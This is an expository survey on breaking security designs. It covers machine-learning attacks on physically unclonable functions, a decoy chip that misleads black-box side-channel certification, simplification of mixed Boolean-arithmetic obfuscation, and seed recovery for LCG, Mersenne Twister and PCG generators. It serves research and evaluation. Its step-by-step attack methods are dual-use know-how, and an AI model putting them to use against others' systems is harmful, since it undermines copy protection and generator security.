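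$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f(x)\,f(y)\sum_i x_i y_i\Big] = \sum_i \hat f(\{i\})^2$$

If the outputs are balanced and no single bit dominates, a threshold function has a degree-one weight of about 2/π (0.64), and only functions close to a threshold function have a weight near that. A parity of two or more bits has a degree-one weight of 0. The full test also handles unbalanced outputs and dominant bits.

Ganji and colleagues report that the 16-, 32- and 64-bit rings differ from every halfspace on at least 20%, 40% and 50% of inputs, based on tests with 100, 1,339 and 63,434 examples. These distances contradict the prediction accuracies they also report. If a halfspace predicts 93.69% of the 64-bit ring's responses, the nearest halfspace differs from that ring on at most about 6.3% of inputs. The accuracies for the 16- and 32-bit rings likewise imply distances of at most about 11% and 8%.

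A distance of 50% would be remarkable because it is the largest possible. "Always 0" and "always 1" are both threshold functions, and one of them must agree with any given function at least half the time. Even the parity of all 64 bits is closer than 50%, since the threshold function "guess odd if at most 31 bits are 1" predicts it correctly 55% of the time.

Chance can't explain the mismatch, because with 31,375 test responses the standard error of the 64-bit accuracy is only about 0.14 percentage points. A bias in the responses also can't explain it, because a chip that nearly always outputs 1 is both easy to predict and close to the threshold function "always 1". Excluding unstable responses doesn't explain it either, since both checks did that.

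The most likely explanation is that the reported percentages are settings of ε that someone read as distances. With high probability, the test accepts every halfspace and rejects every function at least ε away from all halfspaces, but it has no guarantee for functions in between. It could therefore reject a ring that is 6% away even with ε set to 50%. Such a rejection would show only that the ring is not a halfspace, without establishing how far it is from one. The sample sizes are also odd because they rise with the reported percentages, whereas the test should need fewer examples for a larger ε. An error in encoding the challenges could also produce large distances.

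All this is conjecture. Ganji and colleagues present the second check as confirming the first, and there seems to be no published explanation of the conflict. The accuracies are more reliable evidence because they come from comparing predictions directly with the chip's responses.

### Boosting weak rules

*Strong Machine Learning Attack against PUFs with No Mathematical Model* (Ganji, Tajik et al., 2016) showed that an attacker can predict a PUF's responses with more than 95% accuracy without finding the right formula. The attack assumes that a few challenge bits have much more influence than the rest, where a bit's influence is the probability that flipping it changes the response.

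Simple rules supported the assumption. In 30,000 responses from a 64-bit ring, the response was 1 in 71% of cases where challenge bit 61 was 1. A three-bit rule was right 93% of the time, and a seven-bit rule had no exceptions. Yamamoto and colleagues had found a five-bit rule without exceptions in 2,048 responses. But a five-bit rule applies to only one random challenge in 32, or about 64 of those 2,048, so the rule doesn't show that the ring ignores its other bits.

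The theory behind the attack is weaker than the attack. The 2016 paper offers a proof that the bits of every PUF have unequal influence. Its argument is that a PUF can't be a parity, because parities are easy to learn, so the influences must differ. The last step fails because the majority function is not a parity, yet all its bits have equal influence.

The paper also treats the average sensitivity of bistable rings, which is the sum of all the influences, as constant. The measured values for 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bits were 1.25, 1.86, 2.64, 3.6 and 5.17, which grow roughly as √n, or by a factor of about 1.4 with each doubling. A threshold function with normally distributed weights and no offset has an average sensitivity of about 2√n/π. This gives 1.27, 1.80, 2.55, 3.60 and 5.09 for the same sizes, within 4% of every measurement. A random function on 64 bits would average 32. The measured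 values are therefore further evidence that the rings are close to threshold functions, and they make the reported distance of 50% even less plausible.

The growth matters for the proof that the attack works. The proof uses Ehud Friedgut's theorem that a function with average sensitivity k is within ε of a function that depends on only about $e^{2k/\epsilon}$ bits. For k = 5.17, this bound is about a billion bits even at ε = 0.5, an error too large to be useful, and the chip has only 64 bits.

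In practice the attack needs only a weak learner, which is one that finds rules slightly better than guessing. Boosting combines such rules into a strong predictor. The program first learns a simple rule from the examples. It then gives more weight to the examples that the rule got wrong and learns another rule on the reweighted data. After many rounds, the rules vote, and the more accurate ones count for more. If each rule is right on a fraction 1/2 + γ of its weighted examples, the error of the vote on the training data after T rounds is at most

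$$(1-4\gamma^2)^{T/2}$$

With 50 rounds, the bound is 36% if every rule is 60% accurate, and below 0.1% if every rule is 75% accurate.

Ganji and colleagues used a standard boosting program, AdaBoost, on a laptop. They tried three kinds of rule: a single AND of input bits or their negations, a decision tree, and a decision list, which is a series of if-then tests. They also attacked the twisted bistable ring, which keeps both gates of every stage in the circuit to reduce bias. These are the accuracies on 30,000 new challenges after training on 1,000 responses, before boosting and after 50 rounds:

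| Rule | Bistable ring | Twisted ring |
|---|---|---|
| Single AND | 63.73% → 96.80% | 64.90% → 98.40% |
| Decision tree | 75.69% → 95.04% | 75.60% → 95.96% |
| Decision list | 84.59% → 98.32% | 84.34% → 99.37% |

With only 100 responses, all the boosted models still exceeded 82%. The twisted ring, meant as an improvement, was slightly easier to predict.

The gain over the threshold models matters when a verifier requires 128 correct answers. If errors are independent, a forger who is right 93.69% of the time passes about once in 4,000 attempts, and one who is right 98.32% of the time passes about once in nine. Like a threshold function, the boosted model is a weighted vote, but it adds up rules instead of single bits. Boosting found usable features in the data here, whereas someone attacking an arbiter PUF gets suitable features from the circuit diagram.

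These accuracies apply only to stable responses. The team read each response 11 times at each of several moments and dropped the challenge if the readings differed. The dropped challenges probably include many near-ties, which are hard to predict. *A Fourier Analysis Based Attack against Physically Unclonable Functions* describes another provable attack on bistable rings, one that tolerates noise.

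Xu and colleagues proposed XORing several rings as a defence. They reported that more than four rings could resist "the ML modeling methods in this work", and so did not claim more than their experiments could support.

### A decoy key

In the next case, the learners were capable of breaking the system, but their training data misled them. A chip's power consumption depends slightly on the data it processes, and an attacker can use this side channel to recover a key. To test a product, an evaluator may train a model on a device whose keys are known, which is called profiling, and then use the model to attack another device. If the evaluator knows little about the design, the test is called a black-box evaluation.

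In *How to Fool a Black Box Machine Learning Based Side-Channel Security Evaluation*, Bertrand Van Ouytsel, Bronchain and colleagues built a chip to defeat such a test. The chip runs two copies of the AES cipher at the same time. One encrypts with the real key and protects it by masking. The other is an unprotected decoy that replaces each key byte k with k ⊕ δ, where ⊕ is bitwise XOR and δ is a number from 0 to 255 that differs between devices.

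Masking splits each secret value y into two shares, y ⊕ m and m, where m is a fresh random number. If y is a single bit and the power consumed equals the number of 1s in the shares, then the power is 0 or 2 when y = 0 (shares 00 or 11) and always 1 when y = 1 (shares 01 or 10). The average is 1 either way, so an attacker who compares averages learns nothing. But the variance is 1 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, so an evaluator who knows about the masking can compare variances instead.

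The decoy has no mask, so its averages reveal its key byte much more clearly. On any one training device, δ is fixed, so the real intermediate value determines the decoy's value exactly. A learner trained to predict the real value will therefore learn the decoy's power pattern, which is the easiest way to fit the labels. On a device with a different δ, the same pattern points to the wrong key. If the training device has δ = 5, and the target has δ = 12 and a real key byte of 100, the learner should choose 100 ⊕ 5 ⊕ 12 = 109.

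Bertrand Van Ouytsel and colleagues first simulated this design. Every evaluator could use 2,000 profiling measurements for each of the 256 possible values, or 512,000 in all, and up to 30,000 measurements for the attack. The researchers repeated the attack on 20 random keys. The informed evaluator's variance test recovered the key easily. As predicted, a neural network with two hidden layers and a random forest of 200 decision trees both converged on the false key.

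The learners found the key when the training data included the target's δ. Both succeeded after profiling on all 256 values of δ, because the decoy had become random noise to them, and also after profiling on ten values that included the target's. After profiling on ten devices with other values of δ, the correct key byte still ranked only about 70th among the 256 candidates, compared with about 128th for random guessing.

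Measurements on a real programmable chip gave similar results. At a point in the encryption where the signal was weak compared with the noise, only the variance test recovered the key. At a point with a stronger signal, the learners ranked the correct key much higher but still didn't fully recover it. Noise interferes with estimating variances more than with estimating averages, so the decoy misleads learners most when the measurements are noisy.

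The researchers admit that the example is artificial, since few designers would build a chip only to fool a test. But a manufacturer that wants to pass a black-box certification has a reason to optimize for the test rather than for security. They also stress that the problem affects black-box evaluations whether or not they use machine learning, and conclude that certification should not be fully black-box.

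### Getting more from a failed attack

Ganji and Tajik argue in *Physically Unclonable Functions and AI* (2020) that if a few learning algorithms fail on many copies of a PUF, the evaluator may claim only that the design resists those algorithms. They quote Claude Shannon's advice that a cipher designer must be sure that no method, standard or not, will break the system easily.

A failure is more informative when theory predicted success. If a provable learner fails despite having as many examples as its bound requires, the chip probably doesn't belong to the class of functions that the bound assumes. The evaluator should then try a richer representation, as in the boosting attack, rather than declare the chip secure.

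A fair test should also give at least one learner everything the designer knows about the circuit, including any useful change of features. A learner that constructs its own features can find useful ones the designer missed. The evaluator should train on several devices and attack a different one, because with a single training device the decoy looks like the real secret. Checking first that the learner can break a weaker system is sensible but not sufficient. Bertrand Van Ouytsel and colleagues had tuned their learners on simulated chips with and without masking, and the decoy still misled those learners.

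Some attacks don't involve learning. Ganji and Tajik describe one on XOR arbiter PUFs with any number of chains. The attacker, who sees neither the challenges nor the responses, measures the signal delays through a side channel and recovers the hidden values with lattice reduction, a method from cryptanalysis. Common statistical tests can't replace such attacks. Fei and colleagues point out that designs often pass tests of randomness and uniqueness, but then someone models them soon after publication.

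Property testing can rule out a class of functions without first learning the chip, so it is useful before the evaluator chooses a learner. *PUFmeter a Property Testing Tool* presents software for testing PUFs in this way, and Graebnitz (2018), in *Property Testing of Physically Unclonable Functions*, studies degree-one weight as a measure of predictability. A high weight is a warning, because it means some weighted sum of the raw challenge bits predicts the responses better than chance. But a low weight is only weak evidence of security, since a typical 64-stage arbiter PUF has a degree-one weight of about 0.01 on its raw challenge bits and is still easy to predict from the parity features.

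## Arithmetic hidden in obfuscated code

Someone attacking a PUF usually sees only challenges and responses, but a customer attacking a protected program has all of its code and can run pieces of it on any input. Vendors still try to hide short, valuable calculations, such as a licence check or one step of a secret algorithm, by making the code that performs them long and confusing.

### Mixing two kinds of arithmetic

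Zhou and colleagues introduced mixed Boolean-arithmetic (MBA) obfuscation in 2006. It replaces a simple expression with an equivalent one that mixes integer operations (+, −, ×) with bitwise operations, which treat each bit position separately. For example,

$$x + y = (x \oplus y) + 2(x \wedge y)$$

The XOR adds the bits without carrying, the AND marks the positions that produce a carry, and the doubling moves each carry one place to the left. An obfuscator can then rewrite parts of the result repeatedly until the expression for x + y fills a page.

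Ordinary algebra is little help in undoing this, because its laws don't hold across the two kinds of operation. For example, AND doesn't distribute over addition as multiplication does. With x = 2 and y = z = 1, x ∧ (y + z) is 2 but (x ∧ y) + (x ∧ z) is 0. A simplifier can instead apply known identities in reverse, which works if the obfuscator uses only a few. *Loki* (Schloegel, Blazytko and colleagues, 2022) found only 16 different MBA expressions in 7,000 pieces of code protected by Tigress, a well-known academic obfuscator. If the obfuscator uses many identities, the simplifier has to guess which one the obfuscator applied where, and in what order.

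Schloegel and colleagues also cite Zhou's team for the claim that reducing an MBA expression to its simplest form is NP-hard. An expression with only bitwise operators counts as an MBA expression, and it simplifies to 0 exactly when the corresponding logical formula is never true. A simplifier that was fast on every expression would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, the standard hard problem in NP, just as fast. But like the theorem about three-term formulas, this is a worst-case result, and the argument needs many variables. A purely bitwise expression in two variables has a truth table of only four rows, however long it is. The expressions in the usual test sets have between two and six variables.

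### Four inputs instead of a page of text

To simplify (x ⊕ y) + 2(x ∧ y), an attacker can evaluate it with x and y set to 0 or 1. On the inputs (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) it gives 0, 1, 1 and 2. Now suppose that the expression equals $c_0 + c_1x + c_2y + c_3(x \wedge y)$ for some constants. The four values give four equations:

$$c_0 = 0,\quad c_0 + c_1 = 1,\quad c_0 + c_2 = 1,\quad c_0 + c_1 + c_2 + c_3 = 2$$

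The solution is $c_1 = c_2 = 1$ and $c_0 = c_3 = 0$, so the expression is x + y. A page-long version of the same expression would give the same four values.

Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler (2022), in *Efficient Deobfuscation of Linear Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Expressions*, prove that this works for every linear MBA. A linear MBA is a sum $E = \sum_i a_i e_i$, in which each $e_i$ is a bitwise expression and each $a_i$ a constant. Bitwise operators do the same thing at every bit position, so a single function g of t bits, one from each of the t variables, determines the whole expression. With n-bit words,

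$$E(x_1,\dots,x_t) = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} 2^k\, g(\text{the bits at position } k) \pmod{2^n}$$

If every variable is 0 or 1, only the lowest position varies. The other positions contribute $(2^n - 2)\,g(0)$, which is −2g(0) modulo $2^n$. Therefore E(0) = −g(0), and for any combination b of zeros and ones

$$g(b) = E(b) - 2E(0)$$

So $2^t$ evaluations determine g, and therefore the value of E on every input. With two 64-bit variables, four 64-bit coefficients (256 bits in total) describe the function completely, even if the obfuscated text takes megabytes.

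The program SiMBA correctly simplified all 10,000 linear expressions in an existing test set. It took 0.24 milliseconds on average for expressions with two variables and 1.5 milliseconds for those with five. For comparison, the theorem prover Z3 took 16.6 seconds to confirm that one sum in four variables produced by an older simplifier equals x + y.

The attack uses a theorem about 0/1 inputs that Zhou's team had published as a way to generate linear MBAs for obfuscation. Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler, who work for the copy-protection company Denuvo, report that for years nobody noticed the theorem could also be used to undo these MBAs, possibly because the original statement contained an error.

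The method assumes that the expression is linear. The product x × y and the bitwise x ∧ y agree on all four 0/1 inputs, but 2 × 3 is 6 and 2 ∧ 3 is 2. The method can also fail when there are constants inside bitwise operators. For example, x ∧ 2 is 0 for both x = 0 and x = 1, but it is 2 for x = 2. *Deobfuscation of Semi-Linear Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) extends SiMBA to handle such constants. Bit positions remain separate in these expressions, so an attacker can test them one at a time. For two 64-bit variables, this takes 64 × 3 + 1 = 193 inputs.

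Multiplying variables together mixes the bit positions, and Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler doubt that any small set of inputs is enough to determine a nonlinear MBA in general. An adapted version of SiMBA, which looks for linear parts inside a nonlinear expression, simplified 44 of 104 nonlinear examples that an earlier tool had marked as unsolvable.

### Searching for a program that fits

An attacker who can't assume linearity can still ignore the code's text. *Sciduction* (2012) describes treating obfuscated code as an oracle, running it on chosen inputs and then looking for a short program with the same outputs. The difficulty then depends on what the code computes rather than on how the obfuscator wrote it.

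Menguy, Bardin and colleagues (2021), in *AI-based Blackbox Code Deobfuscation*, distinguish two measures of an expression's complexity. Syntactic complexity is the number of operators in the expression as written. Semantic complexity is the number of operators in the smallest equivalent expression in a language with a given set of operators, so it is a description length in that language. MBA rewriting raises only syntactic complexity, as does padding a program with random material, which was enough to satisfy Mohsen and Miranda Pinto's first definition of obfuscation.

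Suppose a program computes

$$t = 2\,(x \vee 2y) - (x \oplus 2y) - y$$

and then checks whether t = 5. The attacker marks this stretch of code, identifies x and y as its inputs and t as its output, and runs it on random inputs. The pair (1, 2) gives 3, (0, 1) gives 1 and (3, 4) gives 7. The tool Syntia, from Blazytko, Contag and colleagues (2017), then looks for a matching expression with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that programmers also use for board games:

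1. Begin the tree with a placeholder U, which can become any expression.
2. Choose a promising unfinished expression in the tree, while leaving some chance for neglected ones.
3. Apply one rule of the grammar, for example to turn U into U + x.
4. Fill the remaining placeholders at random, so that U + x might become y + x, and measure how far the result's outputs are from the recorded ones.
5. Use that distance to score the unfinished expression, and repeat until some finished expression matches every sample.

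Here the answer is x + y, so the program checks whether x + y = 5. But the three samples above don't establish this. They also fit x ∨ y and x ⊕ y, because x and y never have a 1 in the same bit position. A fourth sample, (1, 1) → 2, rules out both alternatives.

Blazytko and colleagues reported that Syntia recovered 489 of 500 random expressions hidden by MBA obfuscation. They also used it to attack VMProtect and Themida, two commercial products that translate a program into instructions for an invented processor and include an interpreter to run them. The interpreter has a small routine, called a handler, for each instruction, and Syntia recovered more than 94% of the handlers for arithmetic instructions.

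### A better search on the same samples

When Menguy and colleagues tested Syntia again in its original configuration, it found only 362 to 376 of the same 500 expressions across 15 runs. They also noticed that only 216 of the 500 were distinct, ignoring variable names. On their own set of 1,110 more varied expressions, Syntia found 34.5% with one minute per expression and 42.3% with ten. It found 10% of the expressions with four inputs and about 1% of those with six.

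They traced the failures to the random filling-in. The same unfinished expression can turn into finished ones with very different outputs, so its score is a poor guide to whether it is worth pursuing. Syntia was in effect trying expressions in order of size. In one test, only 34 of the 341 expressions it solved grew out of the branch it had rated most promising.

Their replacement, Xyntia, works only with finished expressions. It records the code's outputs on 100 inputs and measures the distance between a candidate's outputs $o_i$ and the recorded outputs $o_i^*$ as

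$$\sum_i \log_2\!\left(1 + |o_i - o_i^*|\right)$$

On the four samples above, the candidate x has a distance of about 5.9, y has 4, x ∨ y has 1 and x + y has 0. Xyntia starts from a single variable or constant. It repeatedly replaces a random part of the expression with a variable, a constant or a one-operator expression, and keeps the change if the distance falls. After 100 attempts without improvement, it goes back to the best expression so far, changes it at random and continues from there.

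Xyntia found all 500 of Syntia's expressions in each of 15 runs. On the harder set, with a minute per expression, it found between 1,051 and 1,061 of the 1,110, and Z3 proved its answers correct for about 91% of the whole set. With one second per expression, the proven share was still 78%, nearly twice what Syntia reached in ten minutes. Both tools used only inputs and outputs, so anyone who tested the hidden expressions with Syntia alone would have greatly overestimated their security.

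MBA obfuscation made almost no difference to Xyntia. Its success rate was 95.5% on the plain expressions and 95.4% after Tigress had made them about 800 times larger. Under light obfuscation, Xyntia and QSynth, a competing tool that combines sampling with reading the code, each simplified about 350 of 500 expressions. Under heavy obfuscation, Xyntia still simplified about 350, but QSynth simplified only 133.

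Xyntia handles constants poorly and can miss rare behaviour. The only constant in its language is 1, so it has to build 3 as 1 + 1 + 1, but adding 100 more constants to the language halves its success rate. If a hidden check outputs 1 for one secret number and 0 for every other, the outputs Xyntia samples at random will almost certainly all be 0 and give no information about that number.

### Making the function itself complex

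If an attacker can ignore the text, the defender has to change what the code computes. Menguy and colleagues proposed two ways of doing this. One is to split a simple operation into complicated pieces whose sum is simple. For any complicated expressions $e_1$ and $e_2$,

$$x + y = \big[(x+y) - e_1\big] + \big[e_1 - e_2\big] + e_2$$

Each bracket, and the final $e_2$, becomes a separate handler. They built three sets of 15 such handlers and gave Xyntia an hour for each one:

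| Average operators per handler | Recovered by Xyntia | Increase in operators |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13 of 15 | 21 times |
| 13 | 3 of 15 | 39 times |
| 86 | 1 of 15 | 258 times |

The last column compares the protected code with a single basic operation. By the same measure, three rounds of MBA rewriting in Tigress had an 800-fold overhead and gave no protection against Xyntia. The three pieces still sum to x + y, so an attacker who samples them together has an easy problem again. Menguy's team acknowledge this weakness and suggest duplicating handlers to make the right combination harder to find.

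Their other proposal merges several operations into one handler, which might return x + y if z = 0, x − y if z = 1 and x × y otherwise. Xyntia draws its random inputs from 100 consecutive integers, so only about one of its 95 random samples will have z = 0. Even when the researchers balanced the samples between the cases and added a conditional operator to Xyntia's language, it couldn't recover handlers with more than three nested conditions. Merging adds almost nothing to the run time. However, it doesn't hinder symbolic execution, which runs the code on algebraic symbols instead of numbers and so exposes the conditions directly. The researchers therefore recommend adding a defence against symbolic execution.

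Loki, the obfuscator that Schloegel and colleagues built, combines similar ideas. Each handler computes three to five operations every time it runs, and a key selects the result that counts. Loki also chains operations that depend on each other. For example, a + b, a multiplication by a and an OR become the single operation

$$(a \times (a + b)) \vee (a + b)$$

Only the final result leaves the handler, so an attacker can't sample the steps separately. The team measured an operation's complexity by counting the operators and variables in its shortest form, which gives 9 here. Most of Loki's operations fell between 5 and 13. In a separate test on random expressions, Syntia's success rate had already dropped to about 50% at a complexity of 7.

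Syntia recovered 19% of the operations in Loki's handlers (1,888 of 10,000), compared with 68% for Tigress. Code protected by Loki ran 301 to 482 times slower than the original. Code protected by the commercial obfuscators was slower still in most configurations, and vendors accept such slowdowns because they protect only small parts of a program. Applying Loki to the function that decrypts DVD keys in the VLC media player raised its running time from 3 microseconds to just under a millisecond, which a viewer would not notice.

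The 19% is probably too favourable to the defender, since Schloegel's team used Syntia rather than the much stronger Xyntia. They also switched off MBA rewriting for this test, which was reasonable but in effect concedes that syntactic complexity gives no protection against an attack that only runs the code. It still gives some protection against attackers who read the code. With the key known and MBA rewriting on, symbolic execution simplified 18% of Loki's handlers, compared with 31% of Tigress's.

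Schloegel's team also give a much larger number for the strength of the rewriting itself. Loki chooses from 843,467 expressions up to 30 times in a row, so undoing the rewriting could mean trying $6 \times 10^{177}$ combinations. This number applies only to an attacker who retraces the obfuscator's steps. In one experiment the team hid the operations x + y, x − y, x ∧ y, x ∨ y and x ⊕ y in expressions like Loki's, somewhat simplified so that other tools could read them. MBA-Blast, a predecessor of SiMBA that works on the text of an expression, recovered the operation in 157 of 55,000 cases at Loki's normal settings. But all five operations are linear MBAs, so four evaluations would have identified each one, and a few random inputs would have confirmed the answer.

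Neither defence has the kind of proof that cryptographic obfuscation aims for. The evidence for both is that particular searches failed within their time limits.

### Faster searches and richer languages

*Augmenting Search-based Program Synthesis with Local Inference Rules to Improve Black-box Deobfuscation* (Attias, Bellec and colleagues, 2025) adds algebraic rules to Xyntia's search. Suppose the hidden expression is x + y + 1234 and the search reaches x + y. Every output is then wrong by 1234, and a simple rule can supply the missing constant, which Xyntia would have had to build from ones. The new version is called XSmir. BINSEC (2025), the code-analysis project behind both tools, reports that XSmir has such rules for offsets, masks, and affine and polynomial expressions, and that it outperforms Syntia and Xyntia. The rules enlarge the attacker's language while adding much less work to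 the search than a long list of constants would. An expression that was semantically complex for Xyntia can therefore be simple for XSmir.

Graphics processors have also made plain enumeration practical for small expressions. In *GPU-Accelerated Synthesis of Mixed-Boolean Arithmetic*, Bathie, Mouillon and Fijalkow (2026) number all expressions of a given size. Thousands of parallel threads each turn one number into an expression, test it and discard it. Within a minute, the program solved nearly all random expressions with up to 11 operators and variables and some with up to 16, but none larger. It also solved 90% of an earlier test set from Menguy's team in under a second per problem.

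A typical Loki operation has a size of 9 by this count. Loki also uses shifts, which the program's language lacks, but most of its operations would now be short enough for the program to find. A defender can respond by making operations longer. With five variables, there are about 439 million expressions of up to 10 symbols and over 4 billion of up to 11, so each extra symbol makes the search roughly ten times larger.

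Results on isolated expressions don't always carry over to whole programs. In *DEBRA*, Feng and Xu (2025) obfuscated selected parts of real programs, and their samples crashed the deobfuscation tools they tested. These crashes are better evidence of the tools' limits than of the protection's strength, but an attacker still has to get past them. Menguy (2026) has since announced a talk on using Xyntia to simplify MBA expressions in real applications, including Snapchat.

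### Language models that read the code

Large language models instead work from the text of the code. *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (2025) compares deobfuscation to translation, with obfuscated code as the source language and readable code as the target. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) cites early studies in which models simplified obfuscated source code better than compiler-based optimizers in some settings.

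A larger test gave less encouraging results. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) describes a benchmark of compiled programs under six kinds of obfuscation, including MBA, applied alone and in combination. The models worked on pseudocode, an approximate reconstruction of source code from the compiled program. With all six kinds applied together, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.9% for preserving the program's meaning, and a smaller model trained for deobfuscation scored 58.3%.

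These percentages are hard to interpret because pseudocode doesn't run, so the researchers couldn't compare outputs. Their score instead combines the similarity of two texts, as measured by another neural network, with the overlap in features such as function calls and return values. Code that nobody has deobfuscated can score highly. With instruction substitution, which is similar to MBA obfuscation and swaps instructions for equivalent ones, the obfuscated code scored 86.2% before any model rewrote it. The score fell to 81.6% after DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the code, and to about 80% and 79% with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. The rewritten code was simpler by a standard measure of reading effort, but apparently less faithful to the original. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to newer ones.

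Some defenders now design obfuscation for models. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* describes CodeCipher, which changes a model's numerical representation of code to hide sensitive features but still lets the model complete or translate the code. This kind of protection is specific to one learner's representation, which a tool like Xyntia never uses.

An attacker can also combine the two approaches. Given the surrounding code, a model may predict that a page of MBA text computes x + y, and the attacker can rule out most wrong predictions by running the fragment on a few random inputs. Each test takes a fraction of a second, so the predictions need to be right only occasionally.

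## Random-looking numbers from short programs

A pseudorandom-number generator is a short program that produces a long list of apparently unrelated numbers, whereas obfuscated code is a long text that performs a short calculation. Most generators for simulations and games are designed for speed rather than secrecy, so they make good test cases for comparing attackers. An attacker can apply statistical test suites, algebra or a trained transformer to the same stretch of output, and these methods give very different impressions of how predictable it is.

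### Breaking a small generator

A linear congruential generator (LCG) computes each number from the one before it:

$$x_{t+1} = (a\,x_t + c) \bmod m$$

The multiplier a, the increment c and the modulus m stay fixed. Suppose m is 101 and an attacker sees 5, 38 and 67. Subtracting the formulas for consecutive steps removes c, so each difference between neighbouring outputs is a times the previous difference, modulo 101. The differences are 33 and 29, so a = 29/33 modulo 101. Dividing by 33 modulo 101 means multiplying by 49, because 33 × 49 = 1617 = 16 × 101 + 1. Since 29 × 49 = 1421 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 101, the multiplier is 7. The increment is 38 − 7 × 5 = 3, and the next output will be 7 × 67 + 3 = 472, or 68 modulo 101.

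An attacker who doesn't know the modulus needs a few more outputs. The sequence continues 68, 75, 23, so the differences are 33, 29, 1, 7 and −52. Because each is a times the last, the combination $d_i d_{i+2} - d_{i+1}^2$ is always a multiple of m. Here it gives

$$33 \cdot 1 - 29^2 = -808,\quad 29 \cdot 7 - 1^2 = 202,\quad 1 \cdot (-52) - 7^2 = -101$$

and the greatest common divisor of the three is 101.

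Many generators release only the leading digits of each number. If this one drops the last digit, it outputs 0, 3 and 6 instead of 5, 38 and 67. An attacker who knows a, c and m can try every starting value from 0 to 9. Only 4 and 5 lead to a number in the thirties (31 and 38), and of these only 38 leads to one in the sixties, so the generator started at 5.

When a generator hides 64 bits of a 128-bit state, trying every value is hopeless, but lattice reduction can avoid that search. If c is 0, consecutive states have the form (x, ax, a²x, …) modulo m, and all such points lie on a lattice, which is a regular grid in several dimensions. If c is not 0, taking differences removes it, as before. The truncated outputs give the approximate position of one grid point. When the grid points are further apart than the error in that position, only one of them fits, and lattice reduction can find it.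 Bouillaguet, Martinez and Sauvage (2020), in *Practical seed-recovery for the PCG Pseudo-Random Number Generator*, apply this to lehmer64, which outputs the top half of a 128-bit state. They recover the whole state from three outputs with 31 arithmetic operations.

### What the statistical tests measure

Lehmer64's selling point was that it passes BigCrush, the most demanding set of tests in TestU01, a suite that Pierre L'Ecuyer and Richard Simard published in 2007. A statistical test computes some quantity from a generator's output and compares it with what true randomness would give. For example, a million random bits should contain 500,000 ones, give or take about a thousand. *PCG* (O'Neill, 2014) uses TestU01 to compare most of the popular generators and reports that BigCrush takes around six hours to run.

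Each test covers one kind of pattern. If an LCG has a power-of-two modulus and runs through all m values before repeating, its lowest bit alternates between 0 and 1. That bit passes a test that counts ones, because exactly half its values are ones, but fails a test that compares neighbouring bits. More generally, the k-th lowest bit repeats every $2^k$ steps. A larger state makes these patterns less visible in the high bits, and O'Neill reports that an LCG passes BigCrush with 88 or more bits of state. But the algebra above is almost as easy with 88-bit numbers as with two-digit ones.

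Cryptographers require much more than this. No efficient test may distinguish the output from random bits or, equivalently, no efficient algorithm may predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. A test suite checks a fixed list of patterns that designers can look up in advance. Bouillaguet and colleagues remark that designers of conventional generators look for the simplest and fastest algorithm that passes the currently favoured suite. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a simulation will give correct results, and almost no evidence about whether an attacker could predict the output.

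### 624 outputs of the Mersenne Twister

Python's standard random module uses the Mersenne Twister, which has a state of 624 32-bit words and repeats only after $2^{19937}-1$ steps. It does well on many statistical tests. The generator "tempers" each word before output by combining it with shifted copies of itself. This improves the statistics, but anyone who sees the output can reverse the tempering and recover the original word.

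An 8-bit example shows why. Shifting the word 10110010 right by three places gives 00010110, and XORing the two gives 10100100. An attacker can undo this from left to right. The first three bits, 101, haven't changed. The next three bits of the output are 001, and XORing them with 101 gives back 100. The last two are 00, and XORing them with the first two bits of 100 gives back 10. The real tempering consists of four steps like this one, all of them reversible. As O'Neill points out, an attacker can therefore recover the entire state from 624 outputs, and then run the generator forward without error.

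Hiding part of each output doesn't help much. The generator uses only shifts, masks and XORs, so every output bit is the XOR of certain state bits, which can be identified from the public algorithm. If a program reveals only the top bit of each number, an attacker can collect about 20,000 numbers and solve for the state by Gaussian elimination. That takes roughly 8 trillion bit operations, or a few minutes on a PC that processes 64 bits at a time.

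One statistical test, the linear complexity test, does detect this structure. It searches for the shortest rule that computes each bit as a parity of earlier bits, and O'Neill found that the Mersenne Twister fails it within five seconds. Large LCGs pass it. Yet an attacker needs only three full outputs to break an LCG with a known modulus, compared with 624 for the Mersenne Twister, so the test results rank the two generators' security in the wrong order.

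### Hiding the state behind a rotation

Melissa O'Neill designed the permuted congruential generators (PCG) to improve on both. A PCG runs an LCG internally but scrambles each state before releasing it. Python's main numerical library, NumPy, uses a version called XSL-RR by default, which has a 128-bit state and 64-bit outputs. XSL-RR XORs the two halves of the state, then rotates the 64-bit result right by 0 to 63 places, as determined by the top six bits of the state.

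In a 16-bit version, the top three bits control the rotation. If the state is 10100110 00111101, the halves XOR to 10011011. The top three bits are 101, or 5, so the last five bits move to the front, and the output is 11011100. Each output has 256 possible states, and the short-period low bits no longer stay in one place. The scrambling is very effective against statistical tests. The PCG family members that O'Neill selected pass BigCrush with 49 bits of state or fewer, while a plain LCG needs 88.

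O'Neill also claimed that the scrambling makes prediction "challenging", and wrote that she had designed XSL-RR to make reconstructing the state especially difficult. She counted 191 unknown bits when the increment is also secret: 64 that the output function discards and 127 in the increment, which must be odd. She added that PCG had not received the scrutiny a cipher needs, and that security applications should use a secure generator. The PCG project's website makes the less qualified claim that the generators are "also hard to predict".

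### Recovering the seed

The figure of 191 bits would measure the attacker's work if the only method were to guess all the unknown bits at once. Bouillaguet and colleagues found a way to guess a few of them and calculate the rest. When the attacker knows the increment, the attack on XSL-RR goes as follows:

1. Guess the lowest 19 bits of the state. In an LCG with a power-of-two modulus, low bits never depend on higher ones, so this guess also gives the lowest 19 bits of every later state.
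2. Guess the rotations of three consecutive outputs, at six bits each, and undo them. This gives the XOR of the two halves of each state.
3. Use the 19 known bits at the bottom of the lower half to find the 19 bits at the bottom of the upper half. The rotation number is the top six bits of the upper half, so it gives the top six bits of the lower half in the same way. These two groups are adjacent, and together they make 25 consecutive bits in the middle of each state.
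4. Treat these as the visible top bits of a truncated 64-bit LCG, find the hidden bits with a three-dimensional lattice, and check the guess by recomputing an output.

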